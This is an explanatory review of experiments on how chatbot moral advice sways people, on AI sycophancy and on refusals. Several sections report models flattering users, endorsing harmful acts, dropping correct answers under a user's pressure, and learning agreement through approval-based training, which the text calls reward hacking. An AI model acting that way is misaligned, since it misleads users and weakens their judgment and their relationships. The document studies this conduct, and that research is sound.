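ChatGPT's answers included arguments, which may be what persuaded people. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested this in a preregistered follow-up with 1,269 people, *Justification optional* (2026). Participants read about one sacrificial dilemma and received a recommendation with or without a short justification. They did not accept the justified advice more readily, even when the researchers attributed the advice to a human moral advisor.

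An earlier version, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), says that a "stochastic parrot" (a system that strings words together by probability) with no moral convictions has nothing to recommend it as a moral advisor. But if people also accept unexplained advice from a human, their reasons may have little to do with chatbots. The published article suggests that any advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma.

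### Everyday dilemmas

Landes and colleagues replaced the trolley problem with everyday conflicts between a person's own interests and someone else's. Their first study had 189 participants in the United Kingdom. Each read six dilemmas, including the one about the laptop, with advice that consistently favoured either the altruistic option or the egoistic one. GPT-4o wrote the advice, but half the participants read that it came from Frederick Shields, the supposed philosopher.

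Participants read egoistic or altruistic advice labeled as coming from a human or an AI. Those who read egoistic advice gave more egoistic answers than those who read altruistic advice, by about 13 points on a 100-point slider under one label and 15 under the other. The two gaps did not differ reliably. Participants still rated the human's moral advice as more reliable than the AI's, at 57.6 out of 100 against 51.1.

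Participants also trusted the human more, but only when the advice was altruistic. When the advice was selfish, they trusted both advisors about equally. The result for selfish advice is therefore less surprising, since there was no difference in trust that would make one advisor more persuasive.

In their preregistered second study, the researchers gave people a much better reason for distrust. The 490 participants first answered either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car, then helped test an experimental system called AdviceAI. It was actually GPT-4o, with hidden instructions to give some participants useful advice and others advice that only looked useful. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, AdviceAI said to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three varieties of potted plants.

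After two such exchanges, participants rated the quality of AdviceAI's answers from −50 to 50. The average was 38.0 in the useful group and −33.4 in the absurd group. Following one more piece of advice in the same style, both groups saw AdviceAI give sensible advice on their original dilemma and answered it again. The published statistical model implies these average shifts towards the advice, in points on the slider:

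| AdviceAI's earlier answers | Altruistic advice | Egoistic advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 6.2 | 17.6 |
| Absurd | 11.5 | 17.6 |

AdviceAI was at least as persuasive after giving absurd answers as after giving useful ones. Opposite pieces of advice moved people 29 points apart after absurd answers and 24 points apart after useful ones, but the difference between those figures was not reliable. A rough 95% confidence interval makes it unlikely that the absurd answers reduced AdviceAI's influence by more than about a fifth. The first study provides much weaker evidence. Its interval for the difference between human and AI runs from about 9 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so one advisor could have been almost twice as persuasive as the other.

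Participants in the absurd group did notice AdviceAI's bad record. At the end of the study, they trusted it less than the useful group did and said they would be less willing to follow it. But their average rating of its quality rose from −33.4 to 0.6 after the sensible answer, so they seem to have weighed its most recent answer heavily.

### Good reasons, no reasons and fortune-telling squirrels

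Sensible advice from a bad advisor can persuade people because they see that its reasons are good. Landes and colleagues tested this explanation in a third study, with 663 participants. AdviceAI first gave every participant useful answers, then recommended the egoistic option in the laptop or used car dilemma. It supported this recommendation in one of three ways.

Some participants read the original argument for the egoistic option. Others read only a recommendation to sell online, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to match the original's length. The rest read absurd reasons, for example that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200, and that fortune-telling squirrels favour the higher price.

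The recommendation without reasons moved people 6.9 points towards selling online. The version with good reasons moved them about 9.9 points, calculated from the published averages, which was not reliably more. The version with absurd reasons moved them 6.9 points the other way, towards keeping the promise. The researchers had not predicted this reversal and advise caution about it.

Participants' opinions of the advice followed a different pattern. When AdviceAI gave good reasons, they agreed more strongly that it had done so and more often said that the reasons had made them rethink. They also largely denied that the AI had affected their answers, much like Krügel and colleagues' participants.

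Landes and colleagues conclude that people use a "seems good enough" rule of thumb, in which they check advice for obvious faults and, if they find none, let it sway them without assessing the argument. The researchers compare this to checking AI-written code or a routine AI-written email only for obvious problems. People check each answer separately, which would explain why the mention of squirrels made a difference when AdviceAI's earlier nonsense had not.

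### Other explanations

This account holds only if good reasons added nothing, and the third study can't establish that. Good reasons added an estimated 3 points or so, with a rough 95% confidence interval from −1 to 7, so they may have had no effect or may have doubled the effect of the bare recommendation.

Failing to find a difference is different from finding evidence that there is none. A Bayes factor can help to separate the two:

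BF₀₁ = P(data | no difference) / P(data | some difference).

Maier and colleagues compared donations by people advised by GPT-5.5 with donations by people advised by another participant, and calculated a Bayes factor of 5.2. This means the data were about five times as likely if the two advisors had the same effect as if their effects differed. The researchers count this as moderate evidence, whereas a value near 1 would hardly favour either possibility. The Bayes factor depends on how large a difference one expects if the effects do differ, so it does not settle the question.

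Even if good reasons did add nothing, people may not have been deferring. Anyone reading the laptop dilemma can see that $300 is more than $200, so the argument for selling online adds little. A bare recommendation might have reminded participants of a reason they already had. The restatement could have helped, because it repeated both prices and described the online sale as "a new opportunity". Someone who reads this and decides that the money matters more than they first thought has weighed a reason, even though AdviceAI never presented it as one.

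Participants may also have drifted towards the selfish option because they were answering a second time. In the second study, answers moved about 4 points in that direction when averaged across the groups that received opposite advice. The egoistic advice may have been more persuasive, or people may have had more room to move towards it. But if the shift was drift, it could account for over half of the 6.9 points that Landes and colleagues attribute to the bare recommendation. Drift can't explain the second study's main result, since the answers of people who received opposite advice moved apart.

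The follow-up by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl gives some support to the deference account, because a bare recommendation, with no restatement of the dilemma, influenced participants as much as a justified one. A more direct test would add a group that reads the restated dilemma without a recommendation. If their judgments shifted as much as those of participants who received a recommendation, the recommendation itself would have no effect.

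*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) included a partial version of this control. Its 53 participants rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an underqualified relative. They discussed half the cases with a chatbot that tried to change their rating and half with one that kept to non-moral topics. The average rating was 5.4 out of 9 both before and after the neutral conversations. Time and conversation alone therefore seem to have little effect on ratings, but the neutral chatbot avoided morality, so the result doesn't show what happens when someone goes over the moral question again.

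Another possible explanation for how participants responded to the absurd reasons is that they inferred the case for selling online was weak, because the best argument AdviceAI could find for it involved squirrels. That would be a reaction to the quality of the reasons, although a crude one. The reasons were also so silly that we can't tell from them how bad an argument has to be before people reject it. An argument with an ordinary flaw, such as assuming that the uncle won't mind, would be more informative.

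### A wider range of dilemmas

In the first study, the AI's advice had a reliable effect in three of the six dilemmas. Landes and colleagues chose from those three for the second and third studies, but used only two because testing the third would have required too many participants. The results therefore describe how AI advice persuades people in cases where it works, and it might often have little effect on other everyday problems.

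Wolff's (2026) doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, *What Should (A)I Do?*, used many more dilemmas. The first of its four studies covered nine sacrificial dilemmas, and the second covered twenty everyday ones. AI and human advice had similar effects throughout. In the first study, rule-based advice influenced people's decisions, while utilitarian advice had little effect.

In the third study, participants received advice from an AI and a human at the same time. When the two agreed, participants tended to follow their advice. When the advisors disagreed, participants showed no overall preference for either, although a photograph accompanied the human's advice. They mostly followed the advisor they rated as more helpful. Wolff points out that people may have rated an advisor as helpful because it recommended what they already wanted.

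When the AI and the human disagreed in the sacrificial dilemmas, each additional point on a scale of AI acceptance multiplied the odds of following the AI by 1.35 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.77). There was no reliable link in the everyday dilemmas. People may therefore draw on their general opinion of AI when they have to choose between advisors, and ignore it when they have only one piece of advice. Park and colleagues' finding that people prefer an advisor who shares their values also concerned a choice between advisors, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that giving reasons does little to make people follow advice.

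### When trust fails to predict uptake

Even if a human and an AI are equally persuasive on average, people who trust AI more might be more likely to follow its advice. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, looked for this link among 130 younger and older adults in Japan. Participants judged the switch and footbridge dilemmas, then watched a recording of ChatGPT arguing against their judgments.

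About 32% of people reversed their judgment in the switch dilemma and 37% in the footbridge dilemma. General trust in AI did not reliably predict who reversed their judgment. In both dilemmas, people who had found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse it. In the switch dilemma, people who had felt less confident were also more likely to do so. This fits the suggestion that advice offers a way out of a dilemma, since people who find a decision hard have more reason to want one.

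The percentages probably overstate ChatGPT's influence. The six-point scale had no neutral option, so moving from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" counted as a reversal. An experimenter also reminded participants of their first answer and had them read ChatGPT's objections aloud, which may have pressured them to give way. Tamura and colleagues did not include a group that heard a human's objections or a group that heard no objections. With only 130 participants, they could also have missed a weak link with trust.

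How convincing people find a chatbot may be no better a guide to whether it will change their judgments. Teng and colleagues' participants rated the persuasive chatbot as no more convincing than the neutral one, yet only the persuasive one changed their judgments. For acts that people had initially judged harshly, average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and were 6.8 two weeks later. The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, and here that shift could be mistaken for persuasion. The researchers report further analyses that ruled this out, but choosing at random whether the chatbot argued for leniency or strictness in each case would have avoided the problem.

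People can also trust one advisor more than another without following its advice more. Maier and colleagues' participants trusted GPT-5.5 much more than a human advisor, yet they planned to donate an average of £25.80 after talking to GPT-5.5, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences between these averages was reliable. When the two kinds of advisor suggested an amount, their average suggestions were almost the same, at £36.70 and £35.90. Participants who followed either advisor's suggestion exactly would therefore have given about the same amount.

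When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. But in conversation it seems to have adapted its advice to the person it was advising, and people might have reacted differently if it had told them to give everything away.

### Whether moral deference is bad

Landes and colleagues call deference to AI worrying, partly because they think it makes people dependent. Most people have no such worry about factual matters. It is normal for a student to take a physicist's word about the phases of matter, but it seems strange to believe that eating meat is wrong only because an ethics professor said so. *A plea for moral deference* lists words philosophers have used for this kind of moral deference, including "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy".

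One explanation is that there is no moral knowledge for the professor to pass on. Hills argues in *Moral Testimony* that this would not show there is no reason to trust moral testimony, because testimony could still pass on a true belief, or one better supported than the listener's own. A sceptic would also have to deny that moral beliefs can be true or that some are better justified than others.

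Hills has a different objection. Routley (2024), in *Are the problems of moral and aesthetic testimony a unified problem*, classes her as an "unusability pessimist", someone who thinks that moral testimony may offer knowledge but that people should not simply rely on it. If they do, they miss moral understanding, which is a grasp of why something is right or wrong.

Suppose a reliable advisor tells the laptop's owner to keep the promise, and he obeys without knowing why. He does the right thing, but he may not know what to do in a slightly different case, for instance if the uncle had obtained the promise by lying about the laptop's value. People can often follow factual advice successfully without understanding the reasons for it. A patient who knows the correct dose of a medicine can take it safely without knowing any pharmacology.

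Understanding also affects whether an action deserves moral credit. Kant held that a person must do what duty requires because it is their duty. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* draws on Hills for the idea that someone who grasps the reasons can meet this standard. If the owner keeps his promise because a chatbot told him to, his uncle might reasonably think less of him for it.

A blog post titled *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that understanding is valuable and that testimony provides at best knowledge, but denies that this makes deference bad. Someone who has no idea whether an act is wrong gains knowledge by taking a reliable person's word for it, and loses no understanding because they had none. This seems right about a single decision. The worry about dependence is that, over many decisions, a person who could have worked out the reasons gets used to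 not trying. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test that.

The philosopher David Enoch defends moral deference more forcefully, arguing that refusing to defer can be reckless if you have good reason to think that someone else is more likely to reach a justified verdict. For example, a manager who knows that she favours her friends might do better to let a fair-minded colleague decide whom to lay off. If she insists on deciding herself for the sake of her moral growth, her employees bear the risk of an unfair decision.

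Enoch defends deferring only to someone you reasonably believe is a better judge than you. Krügel and colleagues' participants had little reason to believe this of ChatGPT, and they saw only one of its answers, so they could not know that it had also argued the opposite. Participants in Landes and colleagues' absurd group had direct evidence that AdviceAI was a poor judge but still moved towards its advice. If they were deferring, Enoch's defence does not apply to them.

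If people could see for themselves that the last piece of advice was sensible, they were relying partly on their own judgment. The more that "seems good enough" involves judging the advice, the less it resembles deference. Landes and colleagues say that deference occurs when someone gives another person's word considerable weight as evidence. An average shift of 6.9 points out of 100 hardly looks considerable, although the average may include a minority who changed their minds completely.

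Philosophers who object to moral deference often think that keeping a belief on someone else's word is worse than first adopting it that way, because the person has since had time to think. Landes and colleagues suspect that the changes they found may be short-lived. But in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that longer conversations can have lasting effects. They had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that argued from either rules or consequences. Right afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their leaning towards rule-based judgments and by 0.98 in their leaning towards utilitarian ones. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

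Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that participants had internalised the arguments. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so they may have remembered their earlier answers. A person can also keep believing something for weeks only because an AI said it. To test whether participants had gained any understanding, researchers could ask them to explain their judgments without the chatbot, then give them new dilemmas in which the same reasons point to a different answer.

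## How agreeing with the user affects an AI's credibility

In the experiments on persuasion, researchers usually decided in advance which side the chatbot would take, so it often disagreed with the reader. In ordinary use, chatbots tend to agree. An AI is sycophantic if it tends to agree with or flatter the user regardless of merit, for example by going along with someone who says that Nice is the capital of France. In social sycophancy, the AI affirms the user's actions or self-image. The Decoder describes someone who hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and then asked about it. GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit was that the park had no bins because visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home.

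A chatbot can be socially sycophantic even while contradicting the user. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the answer "You did what's right for you". The chatbot rejects what the user said but tells them what they probably hoped to hear. This kind of sycophancy is also harder to catch than a factual mistake, because the user can't look up whether they did the right thing.

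### How training on approval rewards agreement

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's replies and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) explains that people often prefer sycophantic replies, so this training can teach a model to agree with them. Such learned agreement is an example of reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted the score to measure.

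A simple model shows how little it takes. Suppose that raters score a reply as

*R* = *q* + *b* × *a*,

where *q* is how good they would otherwise think it, *a* is 1 if the reply takes the user's side and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* is the bonus for taking it. If a candid reply has quality *q*₁ and an agreeable one has quality *q*₂, the agreeable one scores higher whenever *b* is greater than *q*₁ − *q*₂. Imagine that the laptop's owner has broken his promise to his uncle and asks whether that was wrong. If the candid reply is half a point better but agreement earns a full point, training will favour telling him that he did nothing wrong. On factual questions, raters who look up the answer may take several points off a false reply. They can't do this for most moral questions, so even a small bonus may decide the result.

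In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that it described as "overly flattering or agreeable". *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) reports that OpenAI acknowledged optimising for short-term user satisfaction, which led to replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, OpenAI also said it was building more guardrails to increase honesty.

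### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues measured social sycophancy in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. They used 3,027 general requests for advice and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. They also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and others vote on whether they were in the wrong. The voters had decided against the poster in every case.

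A language model classified the replies, and the researchers calculated how often each model endorsed the user's action:

endorsement rate = explicit approvals / (explicit approvals + explicit disapprovals).

On the forum posts, the models cleared the user in 51% of cases on average. On the general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The models endorsed the harmful acts 47% of the time, but that rate overstates how often they did so across all the statements because it leaves out replies that took no clear side. The median model took a clear side on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so at the average rate it would have explicitly endorsed about a tenth of all the statements.

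The article's headline figure, that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", seems to be an average of these three results in percentage points. A ratio can't be calculated for the forum posts, because the researchers chose posts where the human affirmation rate was zero.

The 51% figure also helps to show how much a chatbot's approval is worth as evidence. By Bayes' rule, someone who is told that they were in the right should update their odds of having been right as follows:

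odds after = odds before × P(approval | in the right) / P(approval | in the wrong).

Suppose that the forum's verdicts are correct, and that a chatbot clears 90% of people who were in the right and 51% of those who were in the wrong. It is then about 1.8 times as likely to clear someone who was right (0.90/0.51), so a person who was 50% sure they were right should become about 64% sure after it clears them. Approval from a friend who clears 90% of people who were right but only 10% of those who were wrong should make them 90% sure. Approval from a chatbot that clears everyone should not change their confidence at all. The 90% is an assumption, but whatever the true figure, the more often a chatbot approves of people who were wrong, the less its approval should reassure anyone.

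Most tests give a model a single question with no history. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when they also have context from a user's earlier conversations. Thirty-eight students in the United States used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten conflicts adapted from the same Reddit forum, adding a student's conversations in some runs and a short "memory profile" summarizing them in others. They counted a reply as sycophantic only if it never suggested that the user had done something wrong.

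| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No reliable change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No reliable change | No reliable change |

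The memory profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain why it usually had the larger effect. Part of the increase was unrelated to the user. When the researchers added unrelated conversations generated by ChatGPT, sycophancy rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Still, people whose chatbot keeps information about them may get more agreement than participants in a typical experiment, who are using the chatbot for the first time.

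Models also adapt to a user's politics. Brazilian researchers tested 21 models, and all of them shifted their answers to some degree when told whether the user was on the left or the right, according to Agência FAPESP. *AI Pandering* found the strongest adaptation with simulated users who held extreme views. Personalisation may not affect every kind of sycophancy equally, though. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) found, across nine models, that personalisation increased emotional alignment with users, but that its effect on the models' independence of judgment depended on the role they were playing.

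*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026) compared the default behaviour of GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, with three versions instructed to put accuracy first, to be mildly sycophantic or to be strongly sycophantic. The default version gave the answer that matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of questions about philosophy, politics and language research, where 50% would be neutral.

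Naveed and Fain also took 1,591 conflicts from the Reddit forum and had each version of the model judge every conflict twice, once as told by each side. The default version cleared both people in 25% of the conflicts, the accuracy-first version in 19%, and the strongly sycophantic version in 63%. This test doesn't assume that the forum's verdicts are correct. Sometimes nobody is to blame for a quarrel, but all three versions judged the same conflicts, so the gap between 19% and 63% must come from their instructions.

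The researchers also tested how well each version stuck to a correct answer when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong one. The accuracy-first version ended with 82% of its answers correct, the default with 60% and the strongly sycophantic version with 9%. All three scored between 53% and 54% on ordinary knowledge questions without pressure, so the sycophantic version's low score was due to the user's arguments rather than a lack of knowledge.

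### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments on how being agreed with affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum, then read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. One experiment, with 804 people, also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. The other, with 801 people, varied whether the reply was labeled as written by an AI or a human, although an AI had written all the replies.

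In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. The table gives the estimated effects of sycophancy, measured on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, label varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
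| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. Across the experiments, participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher. In the two experiments where every participant knew the adviser was an AI, trust was 6% to 9% higher and willingness to return was about 13% higher. Sycophantic replies therefore did best on quality, trust and uptake, whereas in other experiments these measures often diverged.

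Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies. Writing a letter for an experiment is not the same as sending one, but it takes more effort than answering a question on a slider.

An October 2025 preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reported only two experiments, with 1,604 participants, and did not include the one that varied the label. It put the increase in rated quality at about 9%, and reported that models affirmed users 50% more than humans did, where the journal article gives 49%. In the live chats, sycophancy made people less willing to make amends, but the preprint's text gives this effect as 0.49 instead of −0.49. This is a typing error, since the confidence interval beside it runs from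 −0.75 to −0.22 and the journal article includes the minus sign.

The label experiment's results resembled those of Landes and colleagues' first study. When participants believed a human had written the reply, they rated its quality 0.64 points higher and trusted the adviser's integrity 1.09 points more. But the label did not reliably affect how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. A warm tone did not reliably change their judgments of the conflict either, so making a sycophantic chatbot sound less friendly would probably not make it less influential.

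These experiments compared approval with disapproval, and none included a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The table therefore shows the difference between the effects of a chatbot that sides with the user and one that sides against them, and some of that difference may come from disapproval making people feel less sure of themselves. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants who ended up feeling more in the right may have been correct.

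Scientific American notes that the interactions were also brief. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five preregistered studies of 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. The studies found that sycophantic AI immediately gave people emotional support and raised their self-esteem, but over time made dealing with other people feel harder and less satisfying.

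### Political opinions and one-sided evidence

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) included a neutral comparison. Hedrih (2026) describes the study's three experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot told to validate their views, another with one told to question them, and a third with one given no special instructions. The control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

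Sycophantic chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones did the opposite. People who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. The researchers had told both kinds of chatbot which side to take, so people can apparently see a chatbot as neutral when it is biased toward their own view.

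The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three companies' models, separated one-sided facts from validation, which usually go together. Some chatbots gave facts that supported or opposed the participant's view, and others only validated or disagreed with the participant. One-sided facts accounted for the effect on how extreme and certain participants' views were, and validation accounted for how much they enjoyed the conversation.

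This suggests that sycophancy changes people's minds mainly through what it leaves out. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues similarly found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's perspective. Someone who hears only reasons in their own favour may weigh them sensibly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested this idea with a number puzzle. Participants tried to discover a hidden rule, that the numbers were even. Someone who suspects that the numbers must go up in twos might see 2, 4, 6 and then 8, 10, 12. Both sequences seem to confirm the guess, but they also fit the true rule, so they don't show which is correct. A sequence such as 14, 4, 90 would show that the guess is wrong. Of the participants who received random sequences of even numbers,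 29.5% found the rule, nearly five times the rate among those helped by an ordinary GPT chatbot. The ordinary chatbot behaved no differently from one told to confirm people's guesses.

### When agreement lowers trust

Sun and Wang found that agreeing with the user can backfire. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. Some versions then took the participant's side and argued for it, while others kept presenting both sides. The versions also differed in tone: some praised the participant with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", and others stayed neutral and professional.

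Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, meaning that it did not come across as artificial, insincere or just trying to please:

| Tone | Moved to the user's side | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with the user made the chatbot seem more authentic when its tone was neutral and less authentic when its tone was complimentary. Twenty-six participants who talked to the complimentary version that changed sides to agree with them expressed scepticism about it. One compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. But a participant who talked to the neutral version that changed sides thought it agreed because "I was making good points".

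Sun and Wang conclude that flattery combined with shifting positions reduces trust, but their evidence is indirect. People who found the chatbot more authentic tended to trust it more, so whatever made it seem less authentic should also have reduced trust. However, participants felt less irritated and resistant when the chatbot came round to their view, and this increased their trust. In the researchers' models, this second effect raised trust in the chatbot's competence by about 0.25 points, averaged over both tones. A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that the loss of authenticity would have lowered trust in the flattering version by only about 0.09 points. Even the "yes man" may therefore have gained more trust by agreeing than it lost by seeming fake.

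In Carro's experiment, 100 people answered three questions with definite answers, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half were given ordinary ChatGPT and half a version built to agree with whatever they said. They gave an initial answer to each question and then a final one. Before the final answer, they had to consult the chatbot on the first question but could choose whether to use it on the other two. Of those given ordinary ChatGPT, 94% used it and followed its answer all three times, compared with 58% of those given the sycophantic version.

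After each question, Carro told half the participants in each group the correct answer. Among users of the sycophantic chatbot, stated trust fell reliably only among those told the correct answers. Carro nevertheless argues that agreement by itself caused distrust. Sixteen participants kept following the sycophantic chatbot without learning the answers, and 15 of them said that its replies were unreliable or inaccurate. Most blamed its tendency to agree with them.

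People seem to have noticed that the chatbot agreed with them, but its agreement makes Carro's measure of trust in action hard to interpret. Following a chatbot that agrees with you means keeping your own answer, which people might do whether or not they trust it. Carro also points out that the chatbot's agreement was very exaggerated. The groups were small, and Carro excluded 70 other participants, some because the custom chatbot had failed to be sycophantic.

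### What might explain the difference

Agreement made an AI more credible in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Rathje and colleagues, but less credible in Carro's. One possible explanation is that people distrust agreement only if they notice it. They can recognise it in extreme cases. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people gave chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic much higher sycophancy ratings than less sycophantic ones (a difference of 2.32 standard deviations). This held for both personal and moral conversations. People also raise the issue unprompted. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy and found serious concerns about it in about 9% of them.

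But agreement is harder to recognise when you think you are right. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and the chatbot's agreement more strongly influenced those who saw it as more objective. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* found that agreement may influence people even after they have been warned about it.

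Whether an answer can be checked should also matter, because checking can reveal that the chatbot agreed with a mistake. Carro's results fit this, since stated trust clearly fell only among people who learned the right answers. But users have to learn the answer, and most participants given the number puzzle never found its solution. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people difficult factual questions and let them check a chatbot's answers elsewhere. Some people always checked and others never did. Participants also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm tone. A quarrel with a friend usually has no answer to check. The closest thing is the friend's side of the story, which a sycophantic chatbot tends to leave out.

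Cheng and colleagues' results give little support to the idea that people value agreement more when it concerns themselves. The idea is plausible, since being wrong about a friend threatens one's view of oneself as a decent person more than being wrong about Napoleon does. But agreement improved ratings of quality and trust at least as much for imagined conflicts as for real ones, and its effect on how right people felt was about twice as large for imagined conflicts. People may have held firmer opinions about their own conflicts, which would have left less room for a chatbot to change them. No experiment has compared personal and impersonal questions while keeping everything else the same.

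The studies also differed in what they compared sycophancy with, which may matter more than any of those explanations. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that approved of people with one that disapproved of them. Carro compared a very agreeable chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT, which is itself fairly agreeable. If people dislike being contradicted but gain little from extra agreement, sycophancy would look attractive in the first comparison and pointless or harmful in the second.

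Naveed and Fain's user study supports this explanation. Two hundred Americans discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Their average trust on a five-point scale was 4.26 for the default version and 3.73 for the one told to put accuracy first. The accuracy-first version was also rated lower for satisfaction and respectfulness, although it was instructed to be respectful. Neither sycophantic version scored reliably higher than the default on any of these measures.

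The version people used made no reliable difference to how often they changed their opinions. But their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% with the default. Some people would count that as a benefit, since a good objection should make a person less sure. The loss of confidence may also partly explain why people liked the accuracy-first version less.

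Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy, because users rate sycophantic AIs highly and keep using them. Naveed and Fain's results suggest that this incentive has a limit. A developer who made GPT-5.4-mini more sycophantic would gain no measurable approval, and the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update shows that too much sycophancy can harm a developer. But a developer who made the model more willing to disagree might lose half a point of trust. On this evidence, user ratings would tend to keep sycophancy near its present level rather than steadily increase it.

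That loss of trust might be avoidable if people were reacting to the accuracy-first version's manner rather than its independence. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed both, so they could not separate the two effects. In Sun and Wang's experiment, the chatbot that praised people while still presenting both sides seemed about as authentic as the neutral one that came to agree with them. Several participants said they liked being offered a viewpoint they had not considered.

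## How refusals affect trust in an assistant

A chatbot that disagrees with its user still gives an answer. A chatbot can also refuse the whole request, or partially comply by answering only part of it or only in general terms.

Assistants refuse for different reasons. If the laptop's owner asks how to get into his uncle's email to find out what the uncle would really pay, an assistant may refuse because the answer could do harm. If he asks what the laptop will sell for in six months, it may decline because it doesn't know. If he asks whether it would be wrong to break his promise, it may decline because people disagree about the answer.

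Early research on refusals focused mainly on harmful requests. Brahman, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *The Art of Saying No*, argue for a broader view and classify many other requests that a model should not simply carry out. Ai2's summary of the work, *Broadening the scope of noncompliance*, gives the examples "Name Earth's two moons", which has a false premise, and "What's the best country?", which has no settled answer. The right response ranges from an outright refusal to an answer with a disclaimer. *Cannot or Should Not?* sorts refusals more simply, into those based on inability and those based on principle. A morally contested question, such as whether someone should keep a particular promise, fits neither group well, because a verdict on the promise would endanger nobody and no missing fact would settle it.

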